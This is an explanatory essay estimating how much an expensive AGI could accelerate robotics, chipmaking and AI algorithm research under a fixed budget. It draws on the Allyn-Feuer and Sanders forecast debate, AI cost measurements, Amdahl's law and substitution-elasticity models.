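# How much a high-cost artificial general intelligence could speed up robotics, chipmaking and AI algorithm research on a fixed budget

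## The question and the dispute it comes from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical form of AI that could do nearly all the intellectual work a person can do. A *high-cost AGI* would cost well above a human wage for each hour of equivalent human work. It would be a poor replacement for office staff, but a company or a government might still pay it to do research, because a discovery only has to be made once. Some of that research would address the system's own limits, since better algorithms and chips would make it cheaper to run and better robots would let it act in the physical world.

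The two sides of the dispute disagree widely about how much expensive AGI would speed up those fields. If it sped them up a lot, AGI would soon become cheap, but if it sped them up only a little, AGI could stay expensive for decades.

### A forecast of 0.4%

Part of this dispute took place publicly in 2023, after the foundation Open Philanthropy held an essay contest on the prospects of AI. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated the chance at 0.4% by multiplying ten conditional probabilities.

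The contest asked about AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called this *transformative AGI* and took it to require that such systems already be in large-scale use by the deadline. For "human cost" they used $25 an hour, which has to cover running the AI, a share of the cost of training it, and a robot body where the job needs one. They meant this figure to be generous, since about 90% of the world's workers earn less.

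Their list of cases that would not count includes an AI as intelligent as a human that advises heads of government and writes well-cited papers but needs outsized computing resources. A high-cost AGI could therefore exist for years before 2043 without making their forecast wrong.

Neither author was sceptical of AI in general. Sanders had done doctoral research in semiconductor physics and worked as a research engineer at OpenAI, and Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK. They estimated a 41% chance of transformative AGI by 2100.

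### High cost and physical limits

High cost and the lack of a body are separate handicaps for an AGI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders imagine one that costs only $25 an hour but exists solely in data centres and cannot handle objects in places that nobody has prepared for it. They think its effect on the economy could be fairly small. It would drive some heavy machinery and take over the few jobs that are wholly electronic and pay more than $25 an hour.

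That claim is about employment. In research, the handicap depends on the field. An AI can test a new training algorithm inside a data centre, but chipmaking and robotics research also need a person or a machine to do physical work, such as processing a silicon wafer or picking up a screw that a robot dropped.

In the online discussion of the essay, Sanders wrote that plenty of generally intelligent people would steer robots remotely for $1 an hour, yet hardly anyone employs them to do it. He took this as a sign that existing robot bodies are not good enough for most human jobs, even with a human-level AGI in control. The evidence is imperfect, because a person steering a robot over a network also has to cope with delay and a poor sense of touch. His critic replied that how good a robot's body must be depends on the AI controlling it, and that a sufficiently powerful AI could manage with existing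 robots. But the critic agreed that an AGI of merely human level could not do human-level physical work with the robots of 2023.

### Computing power and its three uses

The usual unit of computing work is the floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. Training an AI is measured in total operations, and running it in operations per second. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders guessed that training a human-equivalent AGI might take 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ operations and that running one might take 10²⁰ to 10²¹ per second. At 2023 prices, running it would cost something like a million dollars an hour.

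A laboratory can spend its computing power in three ways:

- Training builds the finished model.
- Experiments are the trial training runs and tests by which researchers find out whether an idea works. The computing power that goes into them is *experimental compute*.
- Inference is the running of a trained model. For an AGI researcher, *inference compute* is what its own thinking consumes.

These uses compete for a fixed stock of chips. The competition is mild when the researchers are human, because people don't need chips to think. A high-cost AGI runs on chips, which then can't be used for experiments. The essay's estimates of computing needs cover training and inference. Experiments came up in the discussion, where Sanders wrote that even cheap AGIs might not have enough chips for their experiments.

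### Why the authors expected physical constraints to hold

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the objection that none of the obstacles matter because the first AGIs will remove them for later ones. They considered this possible in theory but gave several reasons not to rely on it.

Chip factories and power plants take years to build (the authors estimated three to five years for a new chip factory), and they depend on scarce natural resources that have long timelines of their own. Even an expensive AGI can arrive only after many of the essay's other milestones, so it would probably arrive late in the period, with little time left to change anything. The first AGIs would also probably be human-like or superhuman, but far from omniscient. Thousands of smart people have worked on these logistical problems for decades, and the authors doubted that an AGI would solve them immediately and completely.

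The argument about late arrival is the weakest of these, because it depends on the paper's own timeline for AGI. Someone who expects an expensive AGI in 2030 can disregard it, since that system would have thirteen years to work. The argument about omniscience sets a rather high standard, since an AGI could save several years without solving everything at once. It also leaves open whether the AGI adds the equivalent of ten more engineers or a million, which depends on its price and the budget. The argument about lead times is the hardest to answer, because they hold at any level of intelligence unless intelligence can shorten the building work itself.

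In their estimates, the authors also gave a little weight to wafer output growing by 85% a year for fifteen years, and to solar installations growing at twice their already fast rate. They regarded this as a partial allowance for AGI-driven manufacturing.

### The exchange with readers

One commenter objected that, by the authors' own account, AGI might well exist before 2043, just without the cheap robots, chips and electricity it needs to transform the economy. The commenter thought that even an expensive or bodiless AGI would surely help to supply those things over ten years or so. They suspected "cruxy" disagreements over what a high-cost AGI could do for robotics, semiconductor design and perhaps algorithm design, within limits on computing power, cost and time. A disagreement is a crux if settling it would change somebody's conclusion.

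Sanders agreed with much of this. He wrote that AGI by 2043 was much more likely than transformative AGI by 2043, and that it would rapidly accelerate progress towards transformative AGI. But he said the estimates already accounted for this acceleration, and would have been far more pessimistic if they had only extended past trends. The open question was how large the acceleration would be. He did not expect the industry to move away from semiconductor transistors in under fifteen years, even with superhuman AGI. He guessed, "without much thought", that there was a 3% chance of transformative AGI by 2053.

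In reply to another critic, Sanders guessed that OpenAI then had 400 employees. If AI took over half their work, they could do the work of 800. He thought this would be helpful but hardly a breakthrough, and progress would then be held up by whatever AI still did badly. He also considered a human-level AGI that cost exactly as much as a person. Companies could already hire millions of smart people who do not work on AI, but they don't. "We're not limited by brains," Sanders wrote; the limit is willingness to spend. He called this a massive oversimplification, since AGIs, unlike people, would be easy to copy and improve. Still, he thought that tools that automate half of all work cheaply, or all of it expensively, would probably not speed up progress by orders of magnitude.

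If Sanders is right about AGI at a human wage, his conclusion applies even more strongly to high-cost AGI, at least if it is no better than the people it works beside. But his comparison is weakened by the fact that most of those millions of people could not start doing AI research next month, whereas a copy of a system that can already do it could start immediately.

The critic stressed such differences, arguing that an AGI costing as much as a person would be three to four times as productive simply because it could work around the clock. It could also move between fields, pass on what it had learned to other AGIs, and start or stop work immediately. The critic also objected to looking only at OpenAI, because AI that cheaply did half of all work would promise enough value to attract a flood of new investment to the field. The critic added that cheaper AI of less than human ability would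 be working alongside the AGI.

Sanders agreed about the economic value but kept to his conclusion. He wrote that if AI research is an even mix of capital and labour, with diminishing returns, even a fourfold gain in labour productivity may not look path-breaking from a distance, because AGI researchers also need time and computing power for their experiments. In the simplest textbook model of an even mix, output is the square root of the product of labour and capital, so four times the labour with the same chips gives twice the output. Part of the dispute is about whether a gain of that size is large, since a doubling is a lot for a research manager but very little for somebody who expects progress to become a hundred times faster.

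The critic's points also change once the budget is fixed. Working around the clock saves calendar time, but it doesn't save money if the AGI is paid for by the hour, because each hour past the first forty in a week costs as much as the earlier ones. Copying the AGI avoids the expense of teaching each new worker, but every running copy still needs chips. New investment enlarges the budget, which is a fair answer to Sanders's remark about willingness to spend, but it doesn't change what a given sum buys.

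A third critic thought that automated research would radically shorten the time to AGI and was among the most important considerations in any forecast. The critic argued that AI systems run perhaps ten times as fast as people, and that most environments that matter for software and hardware research can run ten times faster too, so an AI could learn in two years what takes a human researcher twenty. Sanders answered that many skills depend on feedback from the real world, which is slow and expensive to collect. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's essay gives the example of an AI chef who bakes a hundred soufflés in sequence, refining the technique after each, and needs as long as a human chef would. The time taken by steps that must happen one after another, which extra workers cannot shorten, is called *serial time*. Sanders suggested that their disagreement depended most on how fast AI improves itself,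 and the critic thought that was about right.

Sanders pointed out that if training the first AGI takes an enormous stock of chips, nobody can count on that AGI to help build the stock. Only earlier AI systems can help. This is a sound point about the first AGI, but a weaker one about getting from an expensive AGI to a cheap one, since by then the expensive AGI already exists and can help.

Another reader showed how much the forecast depends on this. The essay explicitly lists events that could throw progress off course, such as wars and pandemics, but none that could put it back on course. The reader proposed three, including an expensive superintelligent AGI that makes key scientific breakthroughs. If each had an illustrative 5% chance, the forecast would rise from 0.4% to about 14%. At 1% each, it would still be about 3%. Sanders called the adjustment very reasonable and accepted that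 it leads to much higher numbers. This is in some tension with his earlier reply that the estimates already allowed for acceleration.

### What an answer has to state

The two sides were often talking about different quantities. A *speed-up* is the time an advance would take without the AI divided by the time it takes with it, so an advance that takes four years instead of ten has a speed-up of 2.5. The number means little unless the advance is specified, because building a single robot that can clear a table in a laboratory is very different from building a factory system that turns out 40 million robots a year, roughly the number Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought a transformed economy might need.

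The question also has to specify a deadline and a budget, both in money and in computing power, including how much of the computing power goes to running the AGI itself. The deadline matters because Sanders's estimates for the same technology are 0.4% by 2043, 3% by 2053 and 41% by 2100. A five-year delay could make the 2043 deadline unreachable while barely changing the estimate for 2100.

The size of the speedup also depends on what the AGI is compared with. "Without the AI" can mean the field with its ordinary staff and software, or the same field with the AGI's budget spent on more human researchers. A high-cost AGI can speed up research by the first comparison and slow it down by the second. If $10 million of its work brings an advance forward by one year, and $10 million of human work would have brought it forward by two, then spending the money on the AGI delays the advance by a year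 compared with spending it on researchers.

The estimate begins with the number of research hours the budget buys at the AGI's price. The next task is to identify the steps that more thinking cannot speed up, and to calculate how much faster the research as a whole goes when the other steps speed up. The share of steps that cannot be sped up differs between algorithms, chips and robots, so each field needs its own calculation, checked against what AI systems achieved there in 2025 and 2026. The years saved then go into a forecast of transformative AGI.

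## How much research work a budget buys

The number of research hours a budget buys is the budget divided by the price of an hour. No AGI exists yet, so its hourly price has to come from an estimate of the computing power it would need. That price is the number of operations per second the AGI would perform when thinking at human speed, divided by the number of operations per second that one dollar rents for an hour.

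### A price derived from the brain

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based the AGI's computing needs on the human brain, starting from a 2020 draft report by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. Cotra estimated that the brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses (the junctions between nerve cells), that each fires about once a second, and that each firing counts as one operation. That makes 10¹⁵ operations per second, which she raised to 10¹⁶ in some calculations as a safety margin.

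They thought this far too low. Other researchers had needed an artificial network of about 1,000 units to imitate a single neuron, which suggested multiplying by a thousand. A neuron can also fire about 100 times a second, and it computes whether to fire even when it stays silent, which suggested multiplying by another hundred. Their guess was therefore 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second.

They based the price of computing on Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023. They assumed that it performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second and rents for an optimistic $2.50 an hour, so a dollar rents 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for an hour. An hour of AGI work then costs $250,000 to $2.5 million, which is 10,000 to 100,000 times their target of $25. Cheaper chips alone would not bring the price down to $25, because at the upper estimate the AGI needs about a million H100s, which use about $100,000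 of electricity an hour.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of closing this gap by 2043 at 16%. They divided the AGI's possible computing needs into ten equally likely bands, from a hundred-thousandth of a brain or less to 100,000 brains or more. For hardware, they gave a 50% chance that chips would do ten times as much computing per dollar, a 40% chance that they would do a hundred times as much, and small chances to other outcomes. They then added up the probabilities of the combinations that cost less than $25.

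With chips ten times better, only the lowest band qualifies, and with chips a hundred times better, only the lowest two do. Those three combinations account for 13 of the 16 percentage points, so the forecast depends mostly on whether an AGI can manage with far less computing than a brain. The grid is also coarse, and several combinations land on exactly $25. The forecast counts these as failures, which is defensible because the $25 also has to pay for training and a robot body. Counting them as successes would raise the 16% to about 26%.

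### How the brain comparison can mislead

At Cotra's original 10¹⁵ operations per second, an hour of AGI work would have cost $2.50 in 2023, a tenth of the target. A disagreement about how neurons work can therefore change the price by a factor of up to a million. Joseph Carlsmith's report on the brain's computing power gives a range of roughly 10¹⁵ to 10²¹, which covers both answers.

An AGI could need much less or much more computing than a human brain, so even a perfect measurement of the brain would not tell us what an AGI would cost. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that a call-centre worker's brain has to maintain her sense of smell and athletic reflexes while she is on the phone, and an AGI doing her job would need neither. An AGI can also do arithmetic with a few thousand transistors instead of billions of neurons, and it can learn from text, in which people have already condensed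 raw experience. But evolution has had a very long time to make brains efficient, and engineers still struggle to match muscles or photosynthesis. The first AGI might be so inefficient that it needs as much computing as a thousand brains.

### What $1 billion buys in a year

Suppose a laboratory has $1 billion to spend on AGI work in one year, and count 2,000 hours to a person-year.

| Price per hour | Hours | Person-years | Copies running day and night at human speed |
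|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 40 million | 20,000 | about 4,600 |
| $2,500 | 400,000 | 200 | about 46 |
| $250,000 | 4,000 | 2 | fewer than one |

At $25, the budget buys a larger workforce than most research organisations have, but at $250,000 it can run a single copy for only about 167 days.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses a wage of $150 an hour for a junior AI researcher in *Expenditure horizon* (2026). At that wage, $1 billion buys about 3,300 person-years of work. An AGI at $2,500 an hour therefore has to be about 17 times as useful per hour as a junior researcher before it is the better purchase, and one at $250,000 an hour has to be about 1,700 times as useful. A system that does things no junior researcher can do might be that useful, but it would be too expensive to use as ordinary staff.

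The calculation also assumes that the laboratory can rent as many chips as it can pay for. If its stock of chips is fixed, the research hours available are the smaller of the number the budget buys and the number the chips can run. At 10²⁰ operations per second, one copy of the AGI occupies 100,000 H100s, so a laboratory that owns a million H100s and sets aside a tenth of them for the AGI can run only one copy at a time, however large its budget.

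### How to spend the hours

The 400,000 hours at $2,500 an hour could be 46 copies working at human speed or, if the chips can be linked closely enough to run one train of thought, a single copy thinking 46 times as fast. The fast copy would finish a long argument sooner, while the 46 copies could try different ideas at once. Speed tends to cost extra, since companies that run AI models for customers trade off price against response time.

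Copies of the same AI researcher tend to find the same things, a limit separate from the diminishing returns that affect any large research staff. METR asks why an agent (an AI system that carries out a task on its own) that beats a human on a budget of $1,000 can't be run twice for twice the gain. It answers that an agent may be able to find only certain kinds of improvement, and once it has found those, a second run has little left to find.

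The budget must also be divided between thinking and experiments. METR's study used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time on eight H100s. METR gave each agent constant use of 32 H100s, and experiments made up roughly 70–90% of the cost of most runs. Two prolific human contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records, and one of them said the bottleneck was ideas. METR attributes much of the agents' spending to its own set-up, so the share spent on experiments could differ under another one.

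By contrast, a high-cost AGI's thinking would be expensive relative to computing time. An hour of it, at $250,000, would cost as much as 100,000 hours on an H100, so the AGI should not spend long reasoning about a question that a modest experiment would answer. It should also let people or cheaper AI run the experiments.

A very expensive AGI is therefore probably best consulted only on the few decisions where insight matters most. If a laboratory is about to start a $100 million training run, an hour of advice at $250,000 pays for itself if it takes a quarter of a percentage point off the chance of wasting the run. The 4,000 hours in the table would cover many such decisions.

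However, an AGI consultant has to know the laboratory's situation before it can advise. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the abilities it measures to those of a new hire or a remote contractor with little background knowledge of the project. If the AGI needs 40 hours to learn the project, the laboratory has spent $10 million before it gets any advice. It can spread that cost over many questions if the AGI keeps what it has learned, but the cost may be too high for a single question.

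### What AI work cost in 2025 and 2026

No existing system fits the definition of a high-cost AGI, but researchers have begun to measure what AI work costs. An AI can take ten minutes to do a job that takes a person a day, or the reverse. For this reason METR (2026), in a note on metrics of model ability, argues that money is a more natural scale than time for comparing the two.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord calculated what AI agents cost per human-equivalent hour of work. He used each agent's *time horizon*, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. He divided the cost of attempting a task of that length by the length. From the costs on a METR chart, he also found each model's lowest hourly cost, which ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for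 OpenAI's o3. The human software engineers on the chart cost $120 an hour.

The agents cost much more per hour on tasks nearer the limit of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. o3 cost $350 an hour, nearly three times the human rate, on tasks at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and Ord warns that he had few models to compare and that the prices for OpenAI's were probably too high. For a budget, the exact prices matter less than how they rise with task length. A person costs about the same per hour on an eight-hour task as on a one-hour task, but an agent's hourly price rises steeply as the task approaches the limit of what the agent can do.

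These prices are also relevant to the brain estimate. At Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 2023 rent, 40 cents buys an hour's use of about 1/600,000 of the computing power they attributed to a brain. Some intellectual work therefore needs very little computing, which makes their low bands look more likely. But the work those agents could not do may not be as cheap.

METR's speedrun study compares people and AI agents at cutting training time. METR estimated that people need about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% cut. It then measured each agent's *expenditure horizon*, the budget up to which the agent is better value than people, which ranged from $0 to $3,300 depending on the model. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1.5% in a run that was allowed up to $10,000. The same gain from people would have cost about $3,750. A run that spent the full $10,000 would therefore have cost nearly three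 times as much as people, although the agent was better value for the first few thousand dollars.

The dollar figures depend heavily on how much the human work costs. The horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120 if a 1% gain costs people $1,000, and rises to $14,400 if it costs them $10,000. The estimate of human hours came from two interviews and an AI judge, so METR treats it as very uncertain.

Running a model at the edge of its ability can be expensive. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $3,000 per puzzle to run o3 at its most thorough setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. That would pay METR's junior researcher for 20 hours. The price is long out of date, but it was reasonable to pay it if the aim was to learn what the system could do.

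### The Erdős problems

The best recent evidence on the price of a discovery comes from mathematics. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests AI models on 68 problems posed by Paul Erdős. All were unsolved in August 2026, and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them so that a human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The models had to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Five models each got one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 or 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, one for $218 in 15 hours and the other for $247 in 16 hours. The other four models solved none.

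Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000, since 68 attempts at $300 each come to about $20,000 and produced two solutions. But OpenAI had not published Astra's prices, so the test tracked spending using an older model's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. Failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each. The run also solved a third problem for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it because it exceeded the $300 limit. Including that solution, the run cost about $37,000, or about $12,000 per solution.

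At $150 an hour, $10,000 pays for 67 hours of human work, and few mathematicians would promise a paper in a leading journal for that. But Astra couldn't have guaranteed a particular result either, because nobody knew which problems it could solve until it had tried them. It solved one problem in all six attempts, once for $47, but solved none of 56 others in a total of 172 attempts.

Further attempts, with larger budgets and varying set-ups, brought the total to five solved problems for over $220,000, or about $44,000 each. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), by Epoch AI, which ran the test, stresses that these attempts followed no fixed protocol and do not count towards the score. They still suggest that the price of the next discovery rises quickly. The extra spending, well over $150,000, solved only two new problems, though some of it went on solving the same problems again. On a first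 look, Adamczewski and Bloom judged that the six solutions to the easiest problem contained only three distinct arguments.

Requiring proofs in Lean makes mathematics look more expensive than it is. Epoch AI mentions an AI proof of another Erdős problem that took 18 pages in ordinary prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. AI companies have disclosed little about the experiments behind such results, so outsiders can't calculate what those solutions cost.

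### From attempts to finished work

Providers charge by the *token*, a piece of text about the length of a short word, but how much work a budget buys depends on the cost per completed task. A newer model may have a lower price per token and still cost more per task because it writes far more tokens while reasoning.

Failed attempts also use up the budget. If each attempt costs the same and a laboratory can recognise failure for free, the cost of a success is the cost of an attempt divided by the chance of success. Ord's figure of $350 an hour for o3 is for work that fails half the time, so successful work costs closer to $700 an hour.

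Each hour of successful work costs more as tasks get longer. *Agent economics*, an online analysis, uses a rule of thumb by which an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-hour task has a 25% chance at two hours and about 6% at four. If the agent costs $10 per hour of task length, a successful one-hour task costs $20 on average, counting failed attempts, and a successful four-hour task costs about $640, or $160 an hour. A related analysis, *On economics of ASI agents*, considers a gentler decline in reliability and still finds that costs climb steeply with length. If a long task can be split into short ones, a laboratory can avoid much of this increase by doing so and checking each part.

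The budget also has to cover checking the results, which can cost more than the AI. In METR's study, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains turned out to be noise when METR measured their final versions again. Even for the two best models, the contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth only 50–60% of the measured gain. If every attempt at an Erdős problem had ended in a plausible proof that took a mathematician ten hours to judge, at $150 an hour, each attempt would have cost $1,800 instead of $300, and each solution about $61,000. Lean removed that expense by checking the proofs automatically. No equivalent tool can check everything about a chip design or a robot, so estimates for those fields should include a generous sum for testing.

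### How quickly high-cost AI becomes cheap

All these prices are falling, though estimates of the rate differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracks the cost of reaching a given score on science, mathematics and programming tests between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the models that offered the best value, the price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. After removing the effects of cheaper hardware and stronger competition, the paper attributes a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms.

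Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI had earlier found that the price per token at a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their own lower range partly to newer models using more tokens, which a price per token leaves out. They also compared many more models, and their data start later, so they miss the rapid early price drops of a new technology. Their range is the better guide for planning a research budget because it is based on the cost of running a whole test.

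The table shows how long the cost of an AGI would take to fall to $25 an hour at each rate. The slowest rate, about 27% a year, is the trend in computing per dollar that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took from Nvidia's chips.

| Yearly fall in price | From $2,500 to $25 | From $250,000 to $25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.27-fold (better chips only) | 19 years | 39 years |
| 3-fold (better algorithms only) | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
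| 5-fold | 2.9 years | 5.7 years |
| 10-fold | 2 years | 4 years |
| 1,000-fold | 8 months | 16 months |

The right-hand column shows most of the disagreement about how long AGI would stay expensive. If an AGI arrived in 2030 at $250,000 an hour and its price fell fivefold each year, it would cost $25 an hour before the end of 2035, well ahead of the essay's deadline. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made a single estimate of the AGI's computing needs and did not model how those needs would shrink each year after the first AGI appears. On this point, their 16% looks too low.

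Still, less than two years of data is a weak basis for a six-year forecast. Part of the past decline came from providers cutting their margins, which they can't do forever. The rate also varied with difficulty. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. This is encouraging for a new AGI, because its abilities would be at the top of the range and their price could fall quickly, but it also suggests that the decline slows as a capability gets older.

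Cheap and expensive AGI would probably exist at the same time. The price of reaching any given score fell, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the newest models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because developers kept building larger models that reason for longer. A laboratory with a fixed budget would have to choose each year between more hours of last year's system and fewer hours of a better one.

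A buyer could also wait for the price to fall. If it falls fivefold in a year, the $1 billion that buys 200 person-years at $2,500 an hour would buy 1,000 a year later. Waiting makes sense for work that nobody needs soon, but not for research that would itself bring the price down faster. Prices have fallen this quickly without any AGI, so the decline belongs in the baseline when measuring an AGI's speed-up. An AGI that made itself five times cheaper in a year would only match the lower end of the recent trend.

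## How to calculate a speed-up when some steps cannot be hurried

A research project consists partly of thinking, which an AGI could do faster, and partly of waiting for physical processes, which it often couldn't shorten. The simplest way to estimate the speed-up is to add together the time each part would take.

Suppose a team developing a robot hand spends eight months on a design, then waits four months while a workshop builds and tests it. The team spends another eight months working out what went wrong, and waits four more for a second round of building and testing. The project takes 24 months, of which 16 are thinking and 8 are waiting. If an AGI does the thinking ten times as fast, the 16 months shrink to 1.6 and the project takes 9.6 months, a speed-up of 2.5. Even if the thinking took no time, the team would still wait eight months, so the speed-up could not exceed 3.

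### Amdahl's law

Engineers know the general formula as Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on steps the AI can speed up, and s is how many times faster it makes them. In the example, p is two-thirds. As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches its ceiling of 1/(1 − p).

| The 24-month project | Thinking (months) | Waiting (months) | Total (months) | Speed-up |
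|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the AGI | 16 | 8 | 24 | 1 |
| Thinking twice as fast | 8 | 8 | 16 | 1.5 |
| Thinking ten times as fast | 1.6 | 8 | 9.6 | 2.5 |
| Thinking infinitely fast | 0 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Thinking no faster, one round avoided | 16 | 4 | 20 | 1.2 |
| Thinking ten times as fast, one round avoided | 1.6 | 4 | 5.6 | 4.3 |

Amdahl's law comes from a dispute about computers built from many processors. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, observed that about 40% of the instructions a computer executed went on managing data, which apparently had to be done in sequence. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it to a third, so extra processors could multiply the speed by five to seven at most. He concluded that work on parallel processing was wasted unless sequential processing sped up by nearly as much.

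*AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies the same ceiling to science. Duraisamy guesses that perhaps 90% of what holds up pure mathematics is deep thought and routine mathematical labour, which would cap the speed-up in mathematics at 10 times.

For a high-cost AGI, the budget determines s. A laboratory with 200 researchers and $1 billion a year to spend on AGI could buy another 200 person-years of work each year at $2,500 an hour. If an hour of the AGI's work is worth an hour of a researcher's, and the work divides perfectly, the thinking goes twice as fast and the speed-up is 1.5. At $250,000 an hour, the same budget buys two person-years, so the thinking goes 1% faster and the project finishes about five days early. The laboratory does not come near the ceiling in either case, because the AGI's price, rather than the workshop, is mainly what limits it.

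Gustafson (1988) argued in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* that the law can be too pessimistic, because people with a more powerful machine usually use it to solve larger problems in the same time. He reported results from a machine with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. In three practical applications, sequential work took up 0.4–0.8% of the time on a single processor, which under Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to about 110–200. The laboratory measured speed-ups of more than 1,000 in each case because it had given the larger machine larger problems. The parallel part of the work grew with the problem, while sequential chores such as loading the program did not.

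Gustafson's measure gives the robot-hand team a sevenfold speed-up instead of 2.5-fold. In its usual 24 months, the team could do 160 months' worth of thinking plus the usual eight months of testing, which would have taken 168 months at its old speed. But this measures how much more a team attempts in a given time. A forecast usually needs the time to reach a given advance, which Amdahl's version measures. The sevenfold figure also assumes that a much more ambitious project needs no more rounds of testing. Loading a program did not take longer for a bigger problem, but a more ambitious robot hand may well need more testing.

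### When one input can replace another

Amdahl's law describes a chain of steps, so it suits a single project better than a whole field, where laboratories can substitute one input for another. A laboratory with more researchers can design its experiments more carefully, and one with more chips can try ideas out instead of reasoning about them.

Economists measure how easy such trades are with the *elasticity of substitution*. Suppose labour becomes 1% cheaper relative to computing power, and a laboratory that wants the most research for its money responds by using 0.5% more labour per unit of computing. The elasticity is then 0.5. When it is below 1, a shortage of either input holds back the other. When it is above 1, either can largely take the other's place. The usual formula assumes that the elasticity stays constant:

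output = (a × L^r + (1 − a) × K^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

L is labour and K is capital (here, computing power), each as a multiple of its present amount. σ is the elasticity, and a is the weight of labour. At σ = 1 the formula can't be used because r is zero, and the output is L^a × K^(1 − a) instead. If output means research progress per year, doubling it halves the time to a given advance, so the output figure is also the speed-up.

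The weight a can come from a laboratory's accounts. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a laboratory minimises its costs, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%. If the laboratory spends badly, the share still reflects what its managers believe that percentage to be.

With Sanders's even mix of labour and capital, a is 0.5, and quadrupling a laboratory's labour doubles its output only if the elasticity is 1. If the elasticity is 0.5, r is −1 and output rises to 1/(0.5/4 + 0.5), or 1.6 times its original level. Output can't go above twice that original level, however much labour the laboratory adds. Sanders made a similar point when he wrote that free labour would just make capital the constraint.

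The table also includes a much larger increase in labour, from *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). For its paper, Forethought, a research organisation, asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine each employee replaced by 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, for 900 times the labour. One of the paper's main conclusions was that computing power for experiments would probably be a bottleneck.

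| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 4 times the labour | With 900 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 30 | none |
| 2 | 2.25 | 240 | none |

With four times the labour, the three cases give such similar results that a laboratory could hardly tell which one applied to it, but with 900 times the labour the results differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Evidence from modest productivity gains therefore doesn't settle what happens after very large ones, and attempts to measure the elasticity for AI research have so far been inconclusive.

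At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula is Amdahl's law with a in place of p. But a is a share of spending and p is a share of time, and the two can be very different because a test that costs almost nothing can take four months.

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a 2025 online essay, compares today's AI laboratories with an imaginary one that has the same total computing power but far fewer researchers and much less time. It argues that anyone who expects the imaginary laboratory to make much less progress should expect a laboratory with a huge staff of very fast automated researchers to make correspondingly more.

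The inference works at an elasticity of 1, where raising or cutting labour by the same factor changes output by equal factors, but it fails at lower elasticities. At 0.5, a laboratory with 1/900 of the labour would lose more than 99% of its output, while one with 900 times the labour would only double it. A defender of the bottleneck view can therefore agree that the slow laboratory would do terribly without accepting that the fast one would make huge gains.

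The essay answers that the computing power used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition system of 2012, and 2025, so it is hard to believe that the two inputs are in balance only within a narrow range. A commenter on *Slow corporations* replied that the scarce input might be the number of experiments near the size of the largest models of the day, which did not grow in the same way. The commenter suggested that if nobody had been allowed to run an experiment larger than AlexNet, the extra computing power would probably have stopped helping. So even if the elasticity is right, an estimate can be wrong because it measures the scarce input in the wrong unit.

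### Diminishing returns

Ten times as many researchers rarely make ten times as much progress, because some of them try the same things. Economists often allow for this by raising the number of researchers to a power below 1. With an exponent of 0.4, ten times as many researchers make about 2.5 times as much progress (10^0.4). In the robot-hand project, this reduces s from 10 to 2.5, and the project's overall speed-up falls from 2.5 to 1.7.

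The exponent of 0.4 is only an illustration. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) says that economists have no consensus on the right value. The paper uses 1 in its main calculations and checks the results at 0.75, where ten times the researchers would produce 5.6 times the ideas. It also suggests that a sudden expansion is less effective than a gradual one, because a field that tries to double its research within a year runs short of talent as well as duplicating work.

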